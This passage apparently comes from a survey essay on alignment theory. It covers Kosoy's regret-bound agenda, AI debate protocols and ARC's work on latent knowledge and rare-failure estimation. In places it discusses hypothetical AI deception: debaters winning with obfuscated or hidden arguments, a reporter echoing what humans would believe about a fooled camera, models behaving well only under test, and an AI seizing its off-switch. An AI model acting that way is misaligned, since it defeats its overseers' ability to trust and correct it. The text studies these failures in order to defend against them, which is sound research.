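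Over 100 days, the standard is therefore 60 punctual deliveries. If the courier doesn't know these facts at first and tries the bridge on 20 days when it is at its worst, it can expect 20 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.6 = 56 punctual deliveries, a regret of 4. If the other program is helpful and the bridge works 90 percent of the time, a courier that always takes the ring road can expect 30 fewer punctual deliveries than if it had taken the bridge, but it has no regret because it still meets the standard of 60. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary one, but it needs only a true partial description of the other program, not a correct model of it.

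The assumption that an agent should expect the worst needs justification. Part of the justification is that the true hypothesis limits what Murphy can do, and an agent that learns a more detailed hypothesis can be less cautious. Kosoy has also conjectured that the worst-case rule is the only one that satisfies a set of reasonable axioms, which would make the rule look less arbitrary.

Kosoy had earlier proved that regret proportional to √T is possible for a large class of these problems, but did not show that the necessary calculations are feasible. Kosoy and Pathak give an efficient algorithm for a special case in which actions and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The learner has to discover enough of these equations to choose well.

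A simpler version of the algorithm, whose regret grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, shows the idea. The learner keeps an ellipsoid representing the combinations of action and average outcome it has seen evidence for. It picks the action with the best worst case according to the ellipsoid, repeats that action many times (10,000 times if there are a million rounds), and averages the results to reduce noise. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The learner may never discover all the equations, but it doesn't need to, because the adversary never uses the possibilities it misses.

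The full algorithm brings regret down to about √T, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, which means that those problems almost certainly have no efficient solution. They call the work "a small step" towards what alignment needs, which seems right, because each round in their problem starts afresh and so there are no traps. The delegation theorem deals with traps but assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the infra-Bayesian approach to some problems in which actions change the agent's situation, but an agent in the real world would face traps and incomplete hypotheses together.

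### Defining the user and the user's values

All these theorems take the reward as given. To turn a regret bound into a statement about alignment, one has to replace that reward with the user's own values. Kosoy proposes that an AI is approximately aligned if it approximately maximises the user's utility function, averaged according to the user's beliefs. This criterion still makes sense when the AI knows more than the user, because the AI would start from the user's beliefs and update them on its own, larger body of evidence, as the user would want.

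The criterion does not ask for corrigibility, which Kosoy considers an unnatural concept and therefore hard to formalise. It does require definitions of "user", "utility function" and "beliefs". Her proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, would supply them in four steps. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI would:

1. find all the agents in it;
2. pick out the user, and discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one;
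3. infer the user's utility function;
4. count that utility function when choosing the policy that does best on average over all hypotheses.

The first and third steps rely on a numerical measure of how agent-like a policy is. Roughly, the score is the length of the shortest program that pursues a goal as well as the policy does, minus the length of the program needed to state the goal and the background beliefs, using whichever goal and beliefs give the highest result. If matching a policy at some goal takes a program of at least 900 bits, and stating the goal and beliefs takes 200 bits, the policy scores at least 700.

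This measure is Kosoy's answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's values. The goal of doing exactly what one does fits any behaviour, but it scores zero because it takes as many bits to describe as the person's policy. If the policy takes 1,000 bits, the score is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The measure also rules out the idea that people are trying to do the opposite of what they want, because it only considers goals that the policy achieves. Any method needs an added assumption to avoid the impossibility result, and this one assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they value. A habit that someone wants to break may therefore still look like a goal.

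To find agents in the physical world, Kosoy uses infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which hypotheses describe which computations the universe is running. The AI would look for computations that score highly as agents and use cause and effect to recognise which one is the user. For example, the AI might start up in a room with one person who can read everything it writes and whom it can watch through a camera. The AI and that person would quickly affect each other in a way that no other agent would. Kosoy warns that the room must not contain any other agents. The AI would infer values only from the person as they were before it began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by changing what the person wants.

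Much of this is still informal. The main pieces stand as follows:

| Piece | Status |
|---|---|
| Low regret despite traps, with an advisor | Proved for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions |
| Low regret with only a partial description of the world | Proved for linear problems without traps, with an efficient algorithm for a special case |
| The choice of programming language barely affects the agency measure | Proved |
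| Different versions of the agency measure roughly agree | Open |
| An ideal agent's behaviour determines its utility function, apart from minor differences | False as first stated; other versions open |
| Two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs and evidence come to agree | Informal conjecture |
| A rule that favours simple hypotheses, covers realistic worlds and allows feasible planning | Not yet found |
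| Identifying the user, and the protocol as a whole | Described in words only |

The conjecture about agreement matters because an AI might otherwise reach conclusions its user would reject. For example, a very influential AI might decide that it is probably in a simulation run by someone who wants to control it, and start acting to please that person. Its user, who is much less influential, would have less reason to believe this.

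Another problem is that the 2023 version of the physicalist theory did not let an agent count running a computation as bad in itself. An AI built on it would ignore a user's wish that nobody simulate people in pain. Kosoy later described this as by far the biggest issue with the framework and reported a possible solution.

### Objections and replies

A common objection is that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that people often change their irrational habits when they learn of them, which suggests that the habits come from limited time, limited information or noise rather than from what they value. She also argues that anyone who asks which AI we ought to build is already treating us as having values. She compares a person's utility function to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without difficulty even though it isn't exact, since nobody can say which particles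 belong to the sun.

The comparison shows that an approximate concept can be useful, but astronomers' different ways of drawing the sun's edge give almost the same centre, and nobody has shown that slightly different definitions of a person's values would lead a powerful AI to act in almost the same way. The failed conjecture in the table was an attempt at a much easier result about ideal agents.

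In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), Steven Byrnes is sceptical of using regret bounds to rule out bad behaviour indirectly, and thinks researchers have to tackle such problems directly. The argument for the indirect approach is that an AI that seized control of its own off-switch would score badly on its objective, so a proof that the AI will score well also proves that it won't seize the switch. This inference is valid if the objective penalises seizing the switch and the bound is tight enough, but those conditions are hard to establish for an actual system.

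Nobody has yet established the regret bound for neural networks. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that the average regret of any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must approach zero in the limit, relative to some natural set of starting beliefs. The commenter adds that deep learning systems also satisfy such bounds, though nobody yet knows how to describe the right beliefs or how fast the regret shrinks. Without knowing both, developers cannot use the bound to decide whether a particular model is safe to release.

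The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this gap among its open problems. AISI's *Learning Theory* calls for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for the most advanced models, rather than about idealised reasoners that no computer could run. It suggests looking for a language of hypotheses, perhaps one of Kosoy's, in which planning takes a feasible amount of time. Kosoy thinks today's neural networks may already learn with something like the rule she is looking for, which would favour simple hypotheses. She gives studying these networks lower priority, partly because many academics already do and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it.

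In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution but much less sure it would do so in time. Few people are working on it. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request, she described CORAL as a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in the past year. She asked for money to hire a third researcher but raised none.

Reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* disagree about how the prospect of AI systems doing alignment research should affect its priority. One thinks this kind of theory is overrated compared with plans to automate alignment research. Another asks what the automated researchers would work on, and suggests Kosoy's problems. AI systems could start on the problems that are already stated exactly, such as whether the versions of the agency measure agree. Someone would first have to write the definitions for the steps that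 identify the user.

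## Debate before a judge with limited resources

Kosoy's programme needs a formal definition of the user's values. Research on debate avoids this by treating human judgement as a black box that answers questions. But people can only answer fairly simple questions, and AI systems may produce work too complicated for anyone to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue in front of a person until the person can see which is right. The paper used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to turn "can people supervise a system more capable than themselves?" into a question with a provable answer.

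In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob points out that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side sees no way to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters thought mattered most. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer.

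Under optimal play, each debater makes the statement most likely to win against the other's best replies. Irving and colleagues hoped that telling the truth would then be the best strategy. This depends on their central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They say only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI safety via debate" proves a theorem about debate by replacing the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. By this theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because a computer can reuse memory, some known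 methods for these problems take exponentially many steps. Examples include finding the winner under perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and counting exactly how many primes have at most n binary digits.

The proof uses a standard result that turns any problem in PSPACE into a statement of the form "there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a move x₂ such that …", ending in a condition that is easy to check. Alice chooses the moves, Bob chooses the replies, and the judge checks the condition. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the statement is true.

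### Finding one false step in a million

Irving and colleagues also describe how a debate can settle a dispute about a long calculation. Suppose a program updates a small table of numbers 1,048,576 times. Alice lies about the final table and Bob objects. The judge has time to carry out only one update.

Alice has to state what the table looked like halfway through, after 524,288 updates. If that table is correct, the second half of her account starts with a correct table and ends with a false one. If it is false, the first half does. Bob says which half is faulty, and Alice has to state the table in the middle of that half. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 1,024 updates are left after ten rounds and only one after twenty. The remaining stretch still starts with a correct table and ends with a false one, so the judge carries out that single update and sees that Alice is wrong. If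 she had told the truth throughout, every stretch would have ended with a correct table, and Bob would have lost.

Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round, so a hundred rounds are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ updates. But to say which half is faulty, Bob has to know the correct halfway table, which in general he can find only by running the program. Irving and colleagues assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. A real Bob could not run 2¹⁰⁰ updates, while Alice could still make up false tables with little computation.

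In "AI Safety via Debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei described their complexity results as analogies and did not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In a small experiment, they used a program as the judge and had it recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two agents debated by choosing which pixels to reveal. The result is encouraging, but the agents could reveal only real pixels from the image, whereas debaters using language can also make false statements.

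### Limiting the honest debater's work

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) added the requirement that the honest debater be able to win with not much more work than the task itself takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The judge must do far less work than either debater and ask for very few human judgements. The debaters predict what people would say, while the judge consults actual people, so the number of times the judge does so measures the human labour required.

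Older theorems show that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Those theorems need a precise mathematical description of the whole problem, and they can fail if some steps consult a black box such as human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this limitation by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that need only one prover even when the computation consults a black box.

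Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a computation that takes T steps and uses memory S, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge needs time proportional to S log T. If T is a million, T log T is about 20 million. The judge needs the same number of human judgements whether the computation has a million steps or a billion.

A second protocol lets the judge question separate copies of the debaters that have not seen the earlier messages. Alice writes out the whole computation, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

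People often disagree, so a third protocol treats each human judgement as random. Suppose an AI is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice leaves one out and predicts that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks many people whether the study is flawed, and Alice wins if the proportion who say yes is close enough to three quarters.

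Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if no judgement's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times that amount. With K = 3, shifts of up to one percentage point in the individual judgements would move the final probability by less than three points. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps (1,000 for a million steps). Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol would require millions of judgements about the disputed step. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in Lean has different ones.

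These theorems apply in practice only if a person with enough time could check the whole argument, the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements are right, at least on average. The first condition excludes many of the cases where people most need help. For example, an AI that wrote a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

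### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Alice would have much less work to do if she broke her argument into a few large claims and explained only the one that Bob disputes. But this lets her cheat by breaking an easy question into claims so hard that nobody can tell which is false. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Let x be the product of two large secret primes, as in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme. A fast test shows that x is not prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

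Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test and knows that x is composite, so at least one of her claims is false. To win, he has to pick a range that contains a factor, then a smaller range within it, and so on, which amounts to factoring x. If he has to guess, and only one of the ten claims in each round is false, his chance of picking the false claim in all six rounds is one in a million. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, and she can win without knowing anything that Bob doesn't.

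Barnes saw such arguments arise in experiments. Later experiments have mostly asked whether debate makes judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that it did when the models had been trained to win debates. The paper also describes a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which debate helped people answer questions about stories they had not read. An earlier study of the same set of questions had not found this benefit. Michael and colleagues thought the difference might be that their debates were longer, that their judges could ask questions, or that their judges could not read the story at all. In an online comment, Irving wrote that experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Good results on questions of this kind are therefore little evidence that obfuscated arguments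 are no longer a problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues change Bob's job so that he no longer has to find the false claim. Alice, now called the prover, breaks the question into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She breaks that subclaim down in turn, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. Alice gains if these imply that his earlier estimate was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply that it was wrong in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Alice also gets a small reward at the start based on how well her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

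Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims and both players know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and bets that his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob also says that the main claim, which is true only if all ten are, is almost certainly false. Alice therefore gets little or no starting reward for asserting it and cannot make up for this later.

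An honest Alice could have the opposite problem. Even if all ten subclaims are true, Bob can give each a 90 percent chance and say that the main claim is false. His error on each subclaim is small, so Alice can win very little by exposing it, even though his conclusion is completely wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

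Suppose the conclusion is that most of twelve studies support a drug, and eight of them do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. For the conclusion to fail every time, the eight must be wrong a quarter of the time on average, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead needs all twelve subclaims to be true, it can fail every time even though each subclaim is wrong only one time in twelve, so ρ is 12, which is the least stable a step with twelve subclaims can be.

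The difference matters because the average reward for honesty shrinks as ρ rises. With three levels of subclaims, the number of debates needed to provide a useful training signal is roughly proportional to ρ³, which is 64 when ρ is 4 and 1,728 when ρ is 12.

The main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim that might come up and the argument is stable, she can win on average against any Bob, however powerful. If she is dishonest, some Bob with limited extra computing power can hold her average reward down to roughly what her correct answers earn, even if the argument is unstable. When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects true conclusions as well as false ones, which is safer than accepting false ones. For example, Alice could not use her list of ranges to show that a number is prime, even when it is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest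 that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for delicate mathematical claims and use the protocol where the evidence is noisier.

If training reaches an equilibrium in which Alice does as well as she can against a Bob who responds as well as possible to her, the theorem implies that she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. For ε = 0.01, that is more than 95 percent. But the theorem assumes that the conditions on knowledge and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels. With the same ε, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is one question in 25,600.

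The bound on Bob's extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. The proof treats this factor as a constant because q stays the same as problems get harder, but for twelve subclaims it is about 69 billion.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob. It starts with an estimator that treats all possibilities as equally likely, then corrects its estimates wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, which might take exponential time to work out, so nobody could carry out the procedure. But the procedure stops after a limited number of corrections, which shows that a suitable Bob exists. The proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

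The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version. The theorem was precise enough for others to show that it was false and say what would make it true, which is an advantage of well-posed questions. The same gap in an informal argument for debate could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

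### What remains open about training

Equilibrium theorems are useful only if training gets close to an equilibrium. Through the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme, AISI invited researchers to study whether learning theory can detect when a pair of debaters has stopped improving without reaching the equilibrium, and whether there is a critical learning rate for debate training that guarantees convergence to honest play. The second question becomes exact only once someone chooses a mathematical model of the network and its training. An answer for a simple model might not hold for a large language model.

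Other questions in the programme concern the mistakes that remain after successful training. Prover-estimator debate can guarantee only that answers are right in all but a small fraction of cases. As with low regret, good average performance still allows a single disastrous mistake. AISI asks whether developers can keep the error rate from rising once people use the system in new conditions, and whether they can limit what the system can do when it is wrong. It also asks whether a debate protocol could decline to answer unsafe questions while still guaranteeing low regret. This last question is the closest to being well-posed because regret has a standard definition, though researchers would still need to define which questions are unsafe.

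Another hypothesis is that if debaters must follow more logically consistent rules, false arguments become scarce faster than true ones. This is still an intuition, and AISI asks for both a formal statement and an experiment. Much of the work would be finding the right way to measure the "volume" of possible arguments.

Some members of the AISI team that ran the programme left to help found Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent, where Irving is chief scientist. They joined with Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants to have reasons to expect that good behaviour in controlled conditions will continue elsewhere. It hopes to prove asymptotic guarantees, which show that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given long enough training and enough data.

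Resolution plans to prove such guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and to use experiments to bring practice closer to those assumptions. One of its research questions is which equilibria training can reach, since a debate game would be useless if training could not reach any of its safe equilibria. It plans to work on several approaches at once, including attempts to estimate what a model will do from its internal mechanisms, because it knows of none that is very likely to succeed alone.

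Resolution also intends to automate much of the research, using theory to decide which directions are worth pursuing. Its founders note that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current AI systems are much worse at this than the best human researchers. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, has committed up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on Resolution hiring well enough and needing the computing power.

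### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman systems

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment theory conference in California. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed Resolution's plans and how people might oversee systems more capable than themselves.

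Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions, so no theorem about debate could refute it. A company might have a sound protocol and still apply it carelessly or run out of time to make it work. Another reason for doubt is that the theorems treat human judgements as the standard of truth. A debater much more capable than its judge might find questions that people reliably get wrong, and could then win by giving the same wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list both systematic human errors and the possibility that debaters hide information in the subclaims as problems their protocol leaves open.

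The theorems set no upper limit on how capable the debaters can be. In prover-estimator debate, the computing power Bob needs depends on Alice's, so the guarantee doesn't automatically fail when both exceed human ability. Ordinary human feedback has no comparable guarantee for work that people can't evaluate. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded in June 2026, Irving said he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. He thought the AI companies' plans might still work after that shift, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. Even a theorem with doubtful assumptions could help here, because developers would know which assumptions to test.

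Irving's side does not claim that any one method is likely to succeed. Resolution's founders write that all of their bets could fail, and that one reason for staying independent is to be able to warn people loudly if they find only obstacles. They also expect their theories to be toy models, so experiments could add confidence even after a formal proof. They and Yudkowsky could agree on every theorem and still disagree about how much people can achieve with such partial evidence before someone builds a superintelligence.

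Researchers can test some of this by training debaters on questions with known answers, including ones like the prime number example, and seeing whether honest play wins. It is much harder to test whether people make mistakes that only a superhuman debater would exploit, because finding those mistakes may take a superhuman debater.

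## From hidden knowledge to estimates of rare failures

A debater can win dishonestly if its opponent can't find out what it is hiding. Paul Christiano, who co-invented debate, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, and its researchers have tried to find out what a model knows by examining the model itself. Over five years they replaced their original problem with a series of more exact ones. Each new problem was easier to prove something about but left out part of what made the original important.

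### The diamond and the camera

The original problem, eliciting latent knowledge, is how to make a model report information represented in its internal calculations. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It watches through cameras, operates the doors and alarms, and predicts the result of each possible plan. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The model's internal calculations may reflect that the diamond is gone, but the people watching the screen still see a diamond.

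Developers could train a "reporter" to read those internal calculations and answer the question "is the diamond still there?", rewarding correct answers in scenes that people can check. An honest reporter would do well, but so would one that predicted what a person watching the screen would believe and gave that as its answer. If people label 10,000 scenes correctly, both reporters get a perfect score. Their answers differ only when the camera image misleads people, and people can't label those scenes correctly. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't help.

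To make the problem well-posed, someone would have to define what it means for a network to "know" that the diamond has gone. A network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and the concepts it uses may not match ours. The definition also can't rely on what people would conclude from the footage, because they would be wrong. ARC's early method was to propose a way of training the reporter and then look for a conceivable situation in which it would fail. This could rule out bad proposals, but nobody had defined "conceivable", so the method could not show that a proposal worked.

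ARC later narrowed the question to whether the screen shows a diamond for the usual reason, which is that light bounces off the diamond into the camera. If developers had an explanation of the normal case, they could flag any scene where something else produced the same picture. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) outlines how this "mechanistic anomaly detection" might be used in training. A detector C returns 1 for outputs it classifies as catastrophic and 0 for the rest. A second detector A returns 1 if C returned 0 for an unusual reason. Developers would then train the model to keep the larger of the two numbers as low as possible on average.

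This avoids the need to define "know", but it requires defining "reason" and "usual". In June 2026, ARC researcher Michael Winer wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. He added that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either.

### A conjecture about coincidences

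Anomaly detection assumes that a network's normal behaviour has an explanation. ARC's researchers believe it does, because they think all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation. Other researchers they spoke to disagreed, and the claim was so loose that it was hard to argue about, so in 2025 ARC's researchers stated a version of it exactly.

They started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's "no-coincidence principle", which is that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for it to be otherwise. If the digit 3 turned out to make up 11 percent, they would expect to find an explanation.

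ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this to circuits, which are networks of simple gates that act on bits. A circuit is reversible if each of its gates always gives different outputs for different inputs, so that one can work backwards from the output to the input. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC conjectures that there is a verification algorithm V that runs in polynomial time, takes a circuit C and an advice string w, and meets two conditions:

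- For every C that has property P, there is an advice string w, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, no such advice string makes V accept.

Property P would be an astonishing coincidence in a random circuit. Since the last n bits of the input must be zeros and the other 2n bits can be anything, 2^(2n) inputs qualify. If the circuit scrambles its inputs at random, each of the corresponding outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2^(−n). The probability that none of them does is about

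(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, the circuit acts on 30 bits, and 1,048,576 inputs end in ten zeros. Each has one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of finding none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Circuits with the property are more common than this suggests, because a random circuit isn't a perfectly random shuffle. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property, since it turns the zeros at the end into ones. But that circuit has an obvious structure that can be described in one sentence. The conjecture is in effect that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, that a fairly short string can identify this structure, and that hardly any random circuits have structure of that kind.

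ARC had discarded two simpler versions. The first concerned circuits with a single output bit that always output 1. Under some natural ways of generating random circuits, most circuits give the same output for every input, so always outputting 1 is no coincidence. A verifier could also do well without any explanation by trying a few inputs. The second version concerned circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits that never output all zeros. Trying inputs no longer works, because an exception may be too rare to find, but ordinary random circuits still don't behave like random functions. Computer scientists conjecture that sufficiently deep random reversible circuits do behave like random shuffles.

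The figure of 99 percent is important too. Suppose an ordinary circuit outputs yes or no for each string of n bits. One can build a reversible circuit that reads its first n bits, leaves everything unchanged if the ordinary circuit outputs yes on them, and flips its last n bits if it outputs no. The reversible circuit has property P exactly when the ordinary circuit never outputs yes. A verifier that accepted only circuits with property P could therefore confirm, given a short enough hint, that an ordinary circuit never outputs yes, whenever that is true. This would mean that NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

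The task of ARC's verifier is easier, because it may accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit ignores its first n bits and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n cases then matter, each with probability 2^(−n) of breaking the property, so the circuit has about a 37 percent chance of having it. The verifier must accept every circuit that does have it, so it must treat the fact that the circuit ignores its first n bits as sufficient reason to accept. An advice string stating this fact makes the property plausible without proving it, which is what ARC calls a heuristic argument.

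Refuting the conjecture would be useful to ARC. Its researchers write that they might then lose faith that neural networks can be explained, in their sense of the word, and move to a different line of research. They admit that the conjecture could also be false because of a flaw in its wording that has nothing to do with explanations.

A proof is less likely. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by sheer luck. ARC would be happy with a particular verifier that seemed to work, since it would do for heuristic arguments roughly what a proof checker does for proofs. But even a proof would leave developers far from explaining a real model, because it would not show how to find the advice string, and the verifier might accept strings that don't describe anything we would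 recognise as structure. So although the conjecture is well-posed, ARC would probably learn more from a refutation than from a proof.

### Competing with sampling

ARC now aims to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* describes a simple training scheme in which one process searches for the kinds of input on which the catastrophe detector C goes off most often, while another adjusts the model so that C goes off less often. Both require the average of C over a large set of inputs. The usual way to find an average is to sample, but if the model fails on one input in a billion, a random sample of a million will almost certainly contain no failures.

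Understanding the structure of the model can help a great deal. Suppose the detector goes off only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Measuring the probability of a catastrophe this rare by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately would take only about three million. Multiplying those three probabilities gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. An explanation of the model would have to show whether the conditions are independent.

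Such an estimate is weaker than formal verification, which would prove that the failure never happens. ARC also doesn't require people to understand the explanation. It could be as large and unreadable as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it.

ARC calls its general claim the matching sampling principle. The first version concerned a network with parameters θ and an estimator, an algorithm that reads θ together with an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of θ. For any tolerance ε, the estimator may take about as long as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and it must satisfy

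(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output).

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs. If ε is 0.01 and the network answers yes to half the inputs and no to the rest, sampling takes 10,000 runs and has a typical error of half a percentage point. The estimator has to match that accuracy in about the same time.

There was a loophole in this version, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. The estimator now has to find the average over x for a context chosen at random, using an explanation written before anyone knew the context. If the context is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible averages, far too many to list. The condition became

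average over c of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance.

ARC cannot ask for accuracy in every context, because a context might be an arbitrary program that the explanation would not cover.

The argument for the principle is that if sampling can detect a surprising fact about a network, something in the network must account for it. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and a rough calculation suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49 percent. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the reason is that the circuit uses only ten of its bits, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits to get the exact answer. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest output 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. ARC therefore claims only to match sampling in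 general, although it expects to do much better on trained networks because they have so much structure.

Another version of the principle is about finding the explanation. Under this version, for any training algorithm there is an "explaining" algorithm that monitors the training, takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time, and produces a good enough explanation. ARC doesn't want to rely on the finished network alone, because most cryptographers believe that it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network's weights can be just as hard to interpret, only someone who saw how training produced them could explain them. Even if explaining a model took as many resources as training it, ARC would consider that little to spend on avoiding a catastrophe.

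### What "mechanistic" means

The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator works out the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unchecked cases resemble checked ones.

Winer illustrates this with the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (a little over a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, a sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator could start from the heuristic assumption that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. It would then count only the scores it had checked and estimate the average as 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. It may choose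 which numbers to check at random, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

This rule is meant to guard against deception. If an estimator never generalises from observed behaviour, neither a model nor any part of it can mislead the estimator by behaving well only in tests.

But the missing definition of "mechanistic" is a serious gap. Ordinary sampling already meets the principle's requirements on time and average accuracy, so the principle would be almost trivial without that word. Nobody can prove or refute the principle until the word is defined. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work, and it has led them to many narrower, exact questions. For a given type of network, one can ask for an algorithm that is more accurate than sampling with a given amount of compute, and anyone can check whether a proposed algorithm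 is.

### Results for random networks

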